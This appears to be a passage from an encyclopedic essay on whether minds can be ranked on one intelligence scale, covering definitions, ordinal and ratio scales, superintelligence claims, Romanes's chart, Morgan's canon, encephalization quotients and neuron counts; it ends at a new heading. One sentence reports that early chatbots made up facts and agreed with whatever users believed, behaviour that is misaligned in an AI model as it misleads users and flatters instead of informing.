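# Comparing and ranking minds on a single scale

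## What a single scale for minds requires

A single scale of intelligence orders minds of every kind along one line, from less intelligent to more. People assume such a scale when they call one colleague smarter than another, a dog smarter than a goldfish, or some future computer smarter than everybody. Since the nineteenth century, scientists have tried to turn such comparisons into measurements. Some compared brains, others wrote tests for several species or for people alone, and a few theorists defined intelligence for any possible agent. Every such proposal relies on assumptions about what the word "intelligence" covers and what must be true of a collection of things for them to form a line.

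### What the word covers

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, a definition broad enough to cover people, animals and machines. They call an intelligence more general the wider the range of goals and environments it can handle. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, since even a very simple creature achieves some goals in some environments and nothing finite achieves every goal in every environment. The definition does not refer to consciousness or to how a mind works internally.

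*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found a common core in them: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change.

Many people use "intelligence" in a narrower or different sense. The psychologist Edwin Boring held in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, so an octopus would have none until someone wrote a test for it. Howard Gardner defines it as the ability to solve problems or make products that some culture values. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, restricted the word to the computational part of achieving goals, which excludes physical strength. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor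 and futurist, included efficiency in his definition, requiring an intelligent system to make the best use of limited resources, including time. A mind that needs a year to solve a problem is then less intelligent than one that needs an hour, even if both reach the same answer.

A mind can also be judged by what it can already do or by how fast it learns. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) follows the AI researcher François Chollet in emphasizing how efficiently a system learns new skills over how many it already has. A chess program with many stored openings may rank first on existing skills and last on learning. The definition in terms of goals and environments covers both, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel intend, but they say nobody has a principled way to weigh one against the other.

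Some writers doubt that "intelligence" refers to a single thing. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam describe it as a label humans apply to a mix of separate traits, such as planning, tool use and communication, that happened to help our ancestors and happen to occur together in us. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but exists only for an observer in the right place. If they are right, a scale of intelligence measures how closely a creature resembles a human.

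### Orders, dominance and kinds of scale

In a total order, any two items can be compared. Height gives a total order of people, because for any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. In a partial order, some pairs may not be comparable. Ancestry is a partial order, because your grandmother is an ancestor of both you and your cousin, but neither of you is an ancestor of the other.

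Being incomparable is different from being tied. If two runners tie, the slightest improvement by either one breaks the tie. If two minds are incomparable because each is better at something, a slight improvement in one usually leaves them incomparable.

The most important partial order for minds is dominance. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. Similarly, a flat that is cheaper, larger and nearer to work than another is the better choice whichever of these the tenant cares about most. If it is cheaper but smaller, the better choice depends on the tenant's priorities.

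Scales also differ in which comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only rank, as finishing places in a race show who came first but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. Degrees Celsius are an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Weight in kilograms is a ratio scale, so a 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one.

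This example applies these ideas to three minds that take two tests. The last two columns give a composite score, one number made by weighting and adding the results.

| Mind | Test 1 | Test 2 | Equal weights | Test 2 counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.67 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.33 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.33 |

A and B both dominate C, so no choice of positive weights can put C above either of them. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that falls on Test 2. Then A scores 8 − 5*w* and B scores 4 + 2*w*, and they tie at *w* = 4/7. A wins if *w* is smaller and B wins if it is larger, but the four scores don't determine which *w* to choose.

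The kind of scale can also change the ranking, even when the weights are fixed. If Test 1 is only ordinal, its scores of 8, 4 and 3 could be replaced with 5, 4 and 3, because the order is the same. But with equal weights, A would then average 4 and B would average 5. Averages make sense only if the steps on each scale are equal, and even then the unit matters. With the original Test 1 scores, doubling every mark on Test 2 makes the equal-weight averages 7 for A and 8 for B. If both tests use ratio scales, multiplying the scores makes the ranking independent of the units, but the original scores then give A and B 24 each. So whoever builds the composite also has to choose between adding and multiplying.

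Some researchers combine ordinal ratings into composite scores. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives a computer model a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several task domains and combines the marks into a "generality" score, with a stipulated weight of 0.5 for each broad category. This method assumes that the step from 0 to 0.5 is equal to the step from 0.5 to 1, but ordinal ratings only establish the order of the marks.

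Dominance can rank two minds without weights, but it becomes rare as the number of tests grows. If performance on different tests were independent and no two minds ever tied, one of two randomly chosen minds would dominate the other with probability (1/2)^(*n*−1) for *n* tests. That is one pair in two for two tests, and one pair in 512 for ten.

### The linear model and who relies on it

The linear model of intelligence is the view that all minds fall, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. In a summary of their argument on Schwitzgebel's blog, Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the ordering that most people would recognise, from least to most intelligent: nematodes (tiny worms), frogs, cats, apes and humans.

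Writers on the future of AI extend the line upwards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", matches an individual human, then humanity combined, and finally far surpasses both. They find the same progression in Kurzweil, who in 2005 expected "narrow" AI, good at one function, to broaden step by step until it matched people. Narrow systems rank below humans on this line, even when they beat humans at their one task, because they can do little else.

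Claims about how fast intelligence grows rely on the linear model, although the model itself makes no claim about speed. A graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis, and an ordering of minds is not enough to provide that axis. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the points has meaning, so a curve that shoots upward carries the same information as one that levels off. Saying that a machine's intelligence doubles every year requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no intelligence.

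Bostrom's definition of superintelligence assumes less than his graph does. He defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, is stricter, requiring that in every cognitive domain such a mind either beat all humans by a wide margin or play optimally, as in noughts and crosses, where even optimal play can't beat a good player. A mind that met Yudkowsky's definition would rank above every human under any weighting of those domains, so one can state the idea, and worry about it, without believing that all other minds fit on a single scale.

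### The case against one line

In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account, producing a single number would require somebody to divide cognition into types of task, assign each type a weight, measure how a system performs on each, and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that penalizes gross failure at important tasks. They argue that there is no natural list of goals and environments, and that no fact about minds fixes the weights. A system might score 3.56 on Model X, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible a measure of general intelligence and gives a very different result.

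Choosing the tasks for a single scale is as much a problem as weighting them. Humans can achieve their goals in only a small fraction of possible environments, and almost all our plans would fail immediately in the deep sea or interstellar space. We cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. A list of tasks that humans do well is therefore a small sample, biased in our favor. Even an ordinary human ability like vision is hard to place on the scale. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is little reason to think it is part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision off the list omits a large part of most people's mental life, but including it requires deciding how much it counts relative to puzzle-solving.

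In the worked example, a Model Y exists for A and B because each is better at something. For A and C no reweighting helps, so a critic who wants C on top has to add a third test at which C excels. With an open-ended list of goals, such a test is usually available, so changing the list can reverse more rankings than reweighting can. But a battery that gave most of its weight to hovering in place would rank hummingbirds above physicists, and few people would call it about as plausible as its rivals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This leaves room for a partial order, in which some comparisons hold under every reasonable composite and others hold under none.

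In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider describes "savant systems", AI systems with extreme abilities and significant deficits relative to humans. Her examples are the large language models behind chatbots, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of the internet, but also made up facts and tended to agree with whatever the user already believed. Those particular failings belong to the models of the time, and the category does not depend on them. Schneider contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", AI whose cognitive abilities match those of a normal human. She argues that development may never pass through that stage, since engineers would have to remove superhuman abilities to reach it.

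A believer in the linear model can accept most of this. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, climbers must all pass the three-quarter mark on the way to the summit but can take different paths, and a machine could likewise equal a human overall with a quite different profile of strengths. But they deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They call minds with such unfamiliar profiles "strange intelligence", and they expect AI to remain strange.

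The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that if intelligence had a single dimension, we should be able to rank eight species, including the parrot, gorilla, octopus and dolphin, from least to most intelligent. We have no evidence of any such ranking. The squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and combines that memory with other abilities much weaker than ours. Kelly allows that all these animals might have the same general intelligence, but says there is no single metric to show it. He blames the idea of a single scale on picturing intelligence like loudness, rising in decibels from a small animal to a genius.

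The challenge is a good one, and most readers who try it will get stuck around the dolphin. Kelly concludes from it that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, but that does not follow. Even if the eight animals cannot all be ranked in a single order, some pairs may still be comparable, and a mind that dominated every human would be smarter than humans in a clear sense. Kelly also argues that no such mind will exist, because engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each thing. This holds when materials, energy and time are fixed. A mind with far more of them may beat a smaller one at everything and still lose to specialists of its own size, as A in the example beats C on both tests but loses to B on one.

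*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, parodied this style of reasoning three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. It "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, on the grounds that largeness might mean height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, so "human-level largeness" has no meaning, and that lamp posts exceed us only in narrow dimensions. But a cargo ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would propose, so nobody needs to choose a measure before saying so. The parody thus shows that "nothing can exceed us" does not follow from "there is no single metric". It gives less support to the linear model, because measures of bodily size are few and tend to agree, and whether measures of intelligence tend to agree is the point in dispute.

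*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, defends the concept with an example. Over thirty years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. It argues that something about human brains explains the difference, and that this something is real even if nobody can define it, much as fire burned people before anyone understood combustion. The example shows that some gaps are too wide to result from how abilities are weighted. But a chemistry prize is a very human yardstick, and the example doesn't help compare a parrot with an octopus.

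### When abilities rise and fall together

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that the arbitrary choice of weights matters little if minds that do well at one task tend to do well at the others. Model X and Model Y will then rank minds in nearly the same order, and one number will capture most of the information in the full list of scores. Among humans, scores on very different mental tests do correlate positively, which is the finding behind IQ.

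AI systems show the pattern as well. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated language models as test-takers and AI benchmarks as the tests. The average correlation across eight benchmarks was 0.82. Among 19 models that had all taken the same five benchmarks, a single weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for creative work, with one factor accounting for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six domains.

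Krakauer gives reasons to discount such figures. The models in his sample span several years, and later ones are better at everything, which by itself produces correlations. (Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words.) The models also learn from overlapping text, and their makers tune them to known benchmarks. When Krakauer compared models within shorter periods on four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.43 for models released from September 2024 on. The later group contains four models, so the drop is at best weak evidence.

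If scores on two tests follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, one of two randomly chosen subjects dominates the other, scoring higher on both tests, with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. That probability is 50% with no correlation, about 64% at a correlation of 0.43, and about 81% at 0.82. So even with correlations as high as those Krakauer found across his whole sample, the ranking of roughly one pair in five depends on how the tests are weighted, and adding more tests would increase that share.

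Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. They say a linear scale sacrifices a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". To show that they are weak, they rely on Gardner's view that human abilities are separate and on research into animals whose strengths fit their own niches. The claim is much better supported between species than within ours. The correlations also depend on which minds are measured. People who are good at puzzles tend to have other skills too, but that doesn't show that the same holds for machines or crows. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about language models that score above the human average on IQ tests, and answering it statistically would require data on the new kind of mind.

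### Questions to ask of any scale

A single scale for minds has to specify whether it measures finished skills or speed of learning, and whether it measures success at goals or a stand-in for success such as brain size. It also has to weight different abilities. Even a scale with a single test does this, since it gives every other ability a weight of zero. Trying a few rival weightings helps show which rankings stay the same, and those rankings reflect the minds more than the scale-maker's choices. The kind of scale required depends on the comparison. "Smarter" needs only an ordinal scale, "much smarter" needs a scale on which the size of a step is meaningful, and "ten times smarter" needs a true zero.

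The last question is whether the scale's makers built it around humans. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes two ways this happens in animal research. Experimenters openly compare an animal's performance with that of a human infant or child, or, less noticeably, they choose tasks that suit human strengths such as hand-eye coordination. The problem is hard to avoid entirely because, as *What General Intelligence Requires* notes, humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study, so it is difficult to tell what any intelligent being would need from what humans merely happen to have. A human-centred scale can still be useful if its makers label it as one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do so with "familiar intelligence", which grades a mind by how much it thinks like us. A dog ranks above an octopus on this scale, but that doesn't imply the dog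 is smarter.

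## The ladder of nature and the measurement of brains

For most of history, scholars who ranked living things used a human-centred scale without labelling it as one. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted living things by the powers of their souls: plants feed and grow, animals also perceive, and humans also reason. Each rank has all the powers of the ranks below it, so only humans have every power on his list. Aristotle also graded animals by how complete their young are at birth, which put mammals above birds and birds above most fish. Medieval Christian writers extended this ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, into a great chain of being that ran without gaps from stones up through plants, animals and people to angels and God.

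Darwin's theory of evolution could have led psychologists to abandon the ladder of nature, but they reinterpreted it as an evolutionary sequence. *Early comparative psychology*, a textbook chapter, describes how researchers from Darwin's day until about the 1930s assumed that species fit on one scale from stupidest to brightest, which they called the phylogenetic scale.

### Romanes's chart of animal minds

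Darwin gave all his manuscripts on psychology to the biologist George Romanes, who wanted to trace how minds evolved. The chart that Romanes printed in *Mental Evolution in Animals* in 1883 has fifty numbered levels. Each level stands for a degree of "elaboration", meaning how developed a mind is, and has nothing to do with dates. Animals stop at level 28, and everything above that belongs to humans. Beside the animals, Romanes listed the faculties that he thought first appear at each level and the age at which a human infant reaches it. Tufts University has published a transcription, in which the range from starfish to apes runs as follows:

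| Level | Animals | Human infant | Intellectual faculty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | Anthropoid apes, dog | 15 months | Indefinite morality |
| 27 | Monkeys, cat, elephant | 12 months | Use of tools |
| 26 | Carnivores, rodents, ruminants | 10 months | Understanding of mechanisms |
| 25 | Birds | 8 months | Recognition of pictures, understanding of words, dreaming |
| 24 | Ants, bees and wasps | 5 months | Communication of ideas |
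| 23 | Reptiles, octopuses and their relatives | 4 months | Recognition of persons |
| 22 | Crabs and other higher crustaceans | 14 weeks | Reason |
| 21 | Fish, amphibians | 12 weeks | Association by similarity |
| 20 | Other insects, spiders | 10 weeks | Recognition of offspring |
| 19 | Other molluscs | 7 weeks | Association by contiguity |
| 18 | Insect larvae, segmented worms | 3 weeks | Primary instincts |
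| 17 | Starfish and their relatives | 1 week | Memory |

A separate column lists emotions, from surprise and fear in larvae and worms to shame, remorse, deceit and a sense of the ludicrous in dogs and apes.

Romanes placed each faculty at the lowest level where he had found evidence of it, and much of his evidence was anecdotal. He credited crabs with reason on the basis of an anecdote about a naturalist who threw shells at a shore crab's burrow. One shell rolled in, and the crab carried it away, then removed three others lying near the hole. Romanes argued that he would make the same kind of inference if a stone fell through the roof of his conservatory and he cleared away other stones he saw on the edge of the wall above. His evidence for benevolence in mammals included a cat that took fish bones out to a starving stranger.

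The chart gives a clear ranking only if the faculties accumulate, so that an animal at level 26 can do everything listed from 17 to 26. Romanes knew they don't. He considered the dog "unquestionably superior" to the cat in general intelligence but worse at working latches, and he thought horses and cattle were cleverer with mechanisms than with anything else. Amphibians can recognise individual people, which should put them two levels higher, and fish may be able to reason. He drew a bracket around levels 21 to 23 to show that they overlap. So even on Romanes's own evidence, the dog does not surpass the cat in every faculty, and its higher place depends on how he weighted the faculties, which he never specified.

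The levels are also ordinal at best, so placing a dog at level 28 of 50 does not mean that it has 56% of a human mind. The table includes only faculties that humans have. Romanes gave no level to echolocation or to tracking by scent, so no animal could rank above humans. The column of infant ages also implies that each animal is like a human who stopped developing early.

### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan thought that Romanes read too much into his anecdotes. Morgan had watched his terrier Tony learn to open a garden gate gradually, through many failed attempts, so trial and error was enough to explain the trick. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought Tony understood how the latch worked.

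In 1894 Morgan turned this lesson into a rule, which psychologists now call Morgan's canon. He wrote that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by "higher psychological processes" if processes that "stand lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development" can fairly explain it. The rule became one of the most quoted sentences in psychology, and it helped behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour without referring to inner mental states, gain influence in the twentieth century.

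To apply the canon, a psychologist needs a scale of processes. Trial and error seems lower than insight, but Morgan's wording leaves open what makes it lower. It could have evolved earlier, need a simpler mechanism, or occur in more species, and these criteria can produce different rankings. The canon doesn't strictly require a ranking of animals, since a crow and an ape could both use a high process for one task and a low one for another. But Morgan later added that complex interpretations are acceptable when there is independent evidence that a species is highly intelligent. Under that amendment, the same behaviour may count as insight in a chimpanzee and as habit in a chicken, so the ranking of species affects the evidence that researchers later use to rank them.

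The canon also creates a bias, because a psychologist who chooses the lower process whenever the evidence is unclear will sometimes be wrong, and each mistake will make animals look simpler than they are. In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposes that researchers accept whichever explanation the evidence supports and suspend judgement when it supports neither. Morgan would have reached the same conclusion about Tony under this rule, because he had seen the failed attempts.

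### A branching tree

By the 1960s psychologists had replaced anecdotes with experiments, but many still ranked species on a ladder. M. E. Bitterman, who gave learning problems to fish, turtles, pigeons and other animals, reported which abilities appear "as we ascend the phyletic scale". In *Scala Naturae* (1969), Hodos and Campbell objected that no such scale exists. Living species are the tips of a branching tree, so a series such as fish, turtle, pigeon, rat, monkey and human is not a line of descent. Dewey (2007) explains in a psychology textbook that no cat descended from a rat, and no human from a chimpanzee. There is no reason to expect a slightly smarter rat to think like a cat.

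The lines that led to goldfish and to humans separated more than 400 million years ago, and both have been evolving ever since, so a goldfish does not represent an early stage of human history. Suppose that rats solve a problem that pigeons fail. The ability may have arisen in mammals, or the ancestors of pigeons may have had it and lost it. To tell which happened, a researcher needs results from many branches of the evolutionary tree, or some reason to think that a living species has kept the ancestral condition.

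Ancestry is a partial order, and it doesn't rank living species because none of them is the ancestor of another. It can order a series of real ancestors and descendants, such as the fossil skulls of a single lineage. Hodos and Campbell's argument also allows ranking living species by a stated trait, such as running speed, brain mass or score on a memory test, provided no one presents the ranking as the path that evolution took. But rankings by different traits may differ, and the evolutionary tree gives no reason to prefer one over another.

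The psychologist Gary Greenberg wanted to keep more of the ladder. Replying to Hodos and Campbell, he defended anagenesis, the idea that evolution brings improvement, and treated complexity as the sign of that improvement. He recommended a modified *scala naturae* made of "integrative levels", a concept that the animal psychologist T. C. Schneirla had used. Such levels are compatible with an evolutionary tree, since separate branches can reach the same level independently. But using them still requires a way to measure complexity, and a more complex animal is not necessarily better at solving problems.

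### The encephalization quotient

Brain size seems to be a trait that researchers can measure without choosing any tests. Humans rank well below first in brain mass. The sperm whale's brain, the heaviest of any animal, weighs about 10 kilograms (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, 2014), compared with about 1.35 kilograms for a human brain. Dividing brain mass by body mass puts humans ahead of whales but behind some very small animals. Marmosets, which are not known as the most intelligent monkeys, have brains that make up 2.7% of their body mass, compared with 2% for humans (BuzzFeed News, *Does (Brain) Size Matter?*, 2015).

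Small animals do well on that ratio because brains grow more slowly than bodies from one species to the next. Harry Jerison, a brain researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, therefore compared each brain with the brain expected for a body of that size. Let *E* be brain mass and *P* body mass. If *E* = *kP*^*a*, then log *E* = log *k* + *a* log *P*, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the species should scatter around a straight line with slope *a*. Jerison used *a* = 2/3 and, for mammals with both masses in grams, *k* = 0.12. An exponent of 2/3 is what geometry would give if the brain's workload depended on the area of the body's surface, because area grows with the square of an animal's length and mass with the cube. An animal eight times as heavy as another should then have a brain four times as heavy. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is the actual brain mass divided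 by the expected one:

EQ = *E* / (0.12 × *P*^(2/3))

For a human of 65,000 grams, *P*^(2/3) is about 1,617 and the expected brain weighs 194 grams. The actual brain weighs 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.0. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports a brain of 2,684 grams, about twice the weight of a human's. But minke whales weigh 6.76 tonnes on average, and the expected brain for a body of that size weighs 4,290 grams, so the EQ is only 0.63. An African elephant with a typical brain of 4,600 grams and a typical body of 5 tonnes has an EQ of 1.3.

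Humans now come first by a wide margin. An EQ of 7 means that the brain is seven times as large as the formula predicts, not that the animal is seven times as intelligent as one with an EQ of 1. The prediction depends on which other animals are in the comparison. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the human EQ as seven against other mammals but three against other primates. If our 65-kilogram human gains 25 kilograms, the EQ falls from 7.0 to 5.6 with no change in the brain. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* (Minervini, Accogli and colleagues, 2016) gives an EQ of 0.38 for pigs raised for meat. Farmers breed these pigs for bulk, so the figure may reflect their body weight more than their intelligence.

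Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that either of two flaws is enough to invalidate EQ. First, the line relating brain size to body size differs between groups of mammals, so there is no single expected brain size for a given body size. When he fitted one line to monkeys, apes and insect-eaters together, the largest-brained monkeys and apes fell below it and the smallest-brained insect-eaters fell above it. Second, EQ treats all mammal brains as larger or smaller copies of the same design. Monkeys and apes have, on average, about twice as much neocortex (the layered outer part of the brain) as carnivores with the same size of medulla (the lowest part), so a gram of extra brain is not equivalent in the two groups.

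### Which measure predicts test results

A brain measure is useful as a stand-in for intelligence only if it predicts what animals can do. In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*, Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared several brain measures in non-human primates with an estimate of each group's general ability, taken from an earlier analysis that had pooled many laboratory tests. Overall brain size was the best predictor, EQ did poorly, and neocortex size did no better than whole brain size.

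Later results agree. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed memory tests on 41 primate species. Species with larger brains did better, and the relationship grew stronger as the researchers removed species in which few animals had been tested. EQ did not predict the scores. MacLean and colleagues (2014) found that absolute brain size was also the best predictor of self-control across 36 species of mammals and birds.

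EQ ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests. With round figures of 70 grams of brain and 3 kilograms of body for a capuchin, and 500 grams and 120 kilograms for a gorilla, the capuchin has an EQ of 2.8 and the gorilla 1.7. The error may come from Jerison's exponent of 2/3, which sets how much extra brain a bigger body is expected to need. *A farewell to EQ* (2021) estimates the exponent by comparing males and females in primate species where the sexes differ greatly in size. If the two sexes are equally capable, any difference in their brain size should reflect body size alone. This gives an exponent of about 0.27, far below Jerison's.

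The choice of exponent changes how the gorilla and the capuchin rank. The gorilla's body is 40 times as heavy as the capuchin's, and its brain is 7.1 times as heavy. With an exponent of 2/3, the gorilla would need a brain 11.7 times as heavy to match the capuchin, so it ranks lower. With an exponent of 0.27, it would need a brain only 2.7 times as heavy, so it ranks well above the capuchin.

The lower exponent also makes it doubtful that humans rank first. The four adult pilot whales in Mortensen and colleagues' sample had brains averaging 3,889 grams, nearly three times the human average. At an exponent of 0.27, a whale with a brain that size would rank below a human only if it weighed more than about 3.3 tonnes, and most pilot whales weigh less. The exponent comes from primates and may not apply to whales, but the calculation shows how much the human ranking depends on the size of the correction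 for body size.

In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a university press release about their study, Deaner and colleagues call controlling completely for body size "almost certainly a mistake", but Deaner adds that some adjustment is probably necessary. Men generally have larger brains than women, with no consistent difference in IQ. Deaner also mentions elephants and whales, whose brains outweigh ours although few people can picture them as our intellectual superiors. This second example relies on what people find hard to imagine, rather than on evidence about brains and bodies like the comparison between men and women.

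### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposes a different measure, the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, with no correction for body size. In most groups of mammals, species with a larger cortex have larger and more widely spaced neurons. Primates are largely an exception, so a kilogram of primate cortex contains many more neurons than a kilogram of whale cortex. That would explain why brain mass ranks primates fairly well but fails when whales are included.

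Mortensen and colleagues found the opposite. They sampled the cortex from one half of the brain of each of ten pilot whales killed in a Faroese hunt, counted the cells in thin sections under a microscope, and multiplied the density of neurons by the volume of the cortex. The average was 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the number found in humans by similar methods. They concluded that neuron counts have limited value for comparing intelligence across distantly related groups of animals.

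Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues, a team that includes Herculano-Houzel, think the whale counts are far too high. They dissected the right half of a minke whale's brain, cut its cortex into 148 blocks and ground each block in detergent until only cell nuclei remained. They counted the nuclei using a fluorescent stain and identified those from neurons with an antibody. Doubling the total to include the left half gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the 12.8 billion that an earlier microscope study had estimated for the species. They also predict only about 3 billion for the pilot whale, based on the brains of cows, pigs and related animals.

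These are the rankings that result, with typical round figures for the masses of the elephant and the gorilla:

| Species | Brain mass | EQ | Cortical neurons, dissolved tissue | Cortical neurons, microscope sections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 1.3 | 5.6 billion | no figure |
| Pilot whale | 3,889 g | 2.4 | about 3 billion (predicted) | 37.2 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 0.6 | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
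| Human | 1,350 g | 7.0 | 16 billion | about 20 billion |
| Gorilla | 500 g | 1.7 | 9 billion | no figure |

Humans are fourth of five by brain mass, first by EQ, first by one way of counting neurons and second by the other.

The lower whale counts are more believable. The dissolving method has given consistent results for more than 200 vertebrate species, and the microscope figures would require whale cortex to have several times the neuron density of any comparable mammal's. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of only 198 neurons per whale and scaled up. But the new count comes from one minke whale, and nobody has yet published a count of a pilot whale's brain by the dissolving method. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues also acknowledge that the high counts, if true, would refute Herculano-Houzel's own hypothesis that the number of cortical neurons is the most direct predictor of cognitive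 ability.

The human lead also depends on counting only the cortex. African elephants have about 45 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, for every neuron in the cortex, or roughly 250 billion cerebellar neurons. The ratio in most mammals is about four to one, which would give humans 64 billion. If all neurons count equally, elephants are ahead of humans by a factor of about three. There are good reasons to treat the cortex as more important for reasoning, but they come from studies of what brain regions do and can't be derived from cell counts alone.

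The neuron count gives some results that nobody would have chosen to favor mammals. It ranks minke whales level with macaws, whose brains are tiny by comparison. This supports the measure better than its ranking of humans first does, because many researchers would have rejected it if humans had come second. Willemet quotes a colleague who wrote that the size of elephant and whale brains "gives us pause" and suggests a need to correct for body size. It can be reasonable to choose a measure that fits a case one is sure of. Thermometer makers, for example, mark the scale at the freezing point of water, but nobody can then cite the thermometer as proof that water freezes at zero. Likewise, a brain measure chosen because it ranks humans first gives no new evidence that humans are first, and it has to be justified by how well it predicts the abilities of other species.

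### How people rate minds

If the ladder came from the way people ordinarily think about minds, their ratings of different minds should fall on one line. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested this in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* with an online survey about thirteen characters, including a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, a robot and God. Respondents saw the characters in pairs and judged which had more of a mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain or make plans. The survey covered eighteen capacities.

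The ratings varied along two dimensions, which Gray, Gray and Wegner named "experience" (hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other feelings) and "agency" (self-control, memory, planning and thought). Adults scored high on both. The baby and the dog scored much higher on experience than on agency. God scored highest on agency and near the bottom on experience, and the robot was rated as having some agency but almost no experience. Because God ranked above adults on agency but below them on experience, no single ladder represents what people believe about the two.

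Romanes also separated feeling from intellect, but he tied both to the same fifty levels, so an animal could not rise in one without rising in the other. This works passably for animals but fails for God and robots. The case against a single dimension is weaker than it sounds, though, because the first factor accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and the second for only 8%. A single number would therefore recover most of the information about these thirteen characters. Moreover, the study measured beliefs about minds rather than minds themselves. A scale of intelligence alone would correspond roughly to agency, and people may well agree on a single order for that scale.

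### An inflated picture of human thought

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that even careful comparisons with humans are often unfair, because researchers compare animals with an idealised human. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), he calls this mistake anthropofabulation, a blend of "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation" (inventing false explanations that one sincerely believes). A researcher assumes that people solve a problem by explicit reasoning or deep insight. When an animal solves it using simple cues and associations, the researcher concludes that it lacks the human ability, without checking whether people also rely on cues and associations.

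People are poor judges of how their own minds work. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out side by side. The pairs were identical, and most shoppers favoured those towards the right. They said they chose on quality, and none mentioned position. If a psychologist took those explanations at face value and used them to set a standard for "evaluating goods", the shoppers themselves would fail it.

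Buckner's remedy draws on David Hume, who held that an explanation for a mental operation shared by people and animals must apply to both. Morgan's canon then applies to humans as well. Most people open an unfamiliar gate by pushing and pulling at the latch until it gives, as Tony did, and may say afterwards that they worked out the mechanism. Tony's method therefore cannot show a difference between dogs and people until somebody has watched people at the gate.

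Researchers can still use human-centred measures. Romanes defended them by arguing that human minds are the only ones we know from the inside, and so provide "the best available pattern" for guessing at others. He accepted that the guess becomes less reliable as animals become less like us, and he claimed very little about insects. His defence justifies using humans as a source of ideas about what to look for, but not treating human performance as the top of the scale.

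Some questions are also about humans. For example, researchers studying how language evolved have good reason to ask which animals come closest to having it, and a bat's superior echolocation is irrelevant. A scale of similarity to humans is right for such questions, but researchers should test real people for the human end of the scale, using the same task as for the animals and, where possible, no spoken instructions, since the animals could not receive them.

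## Giving the same tests to different species

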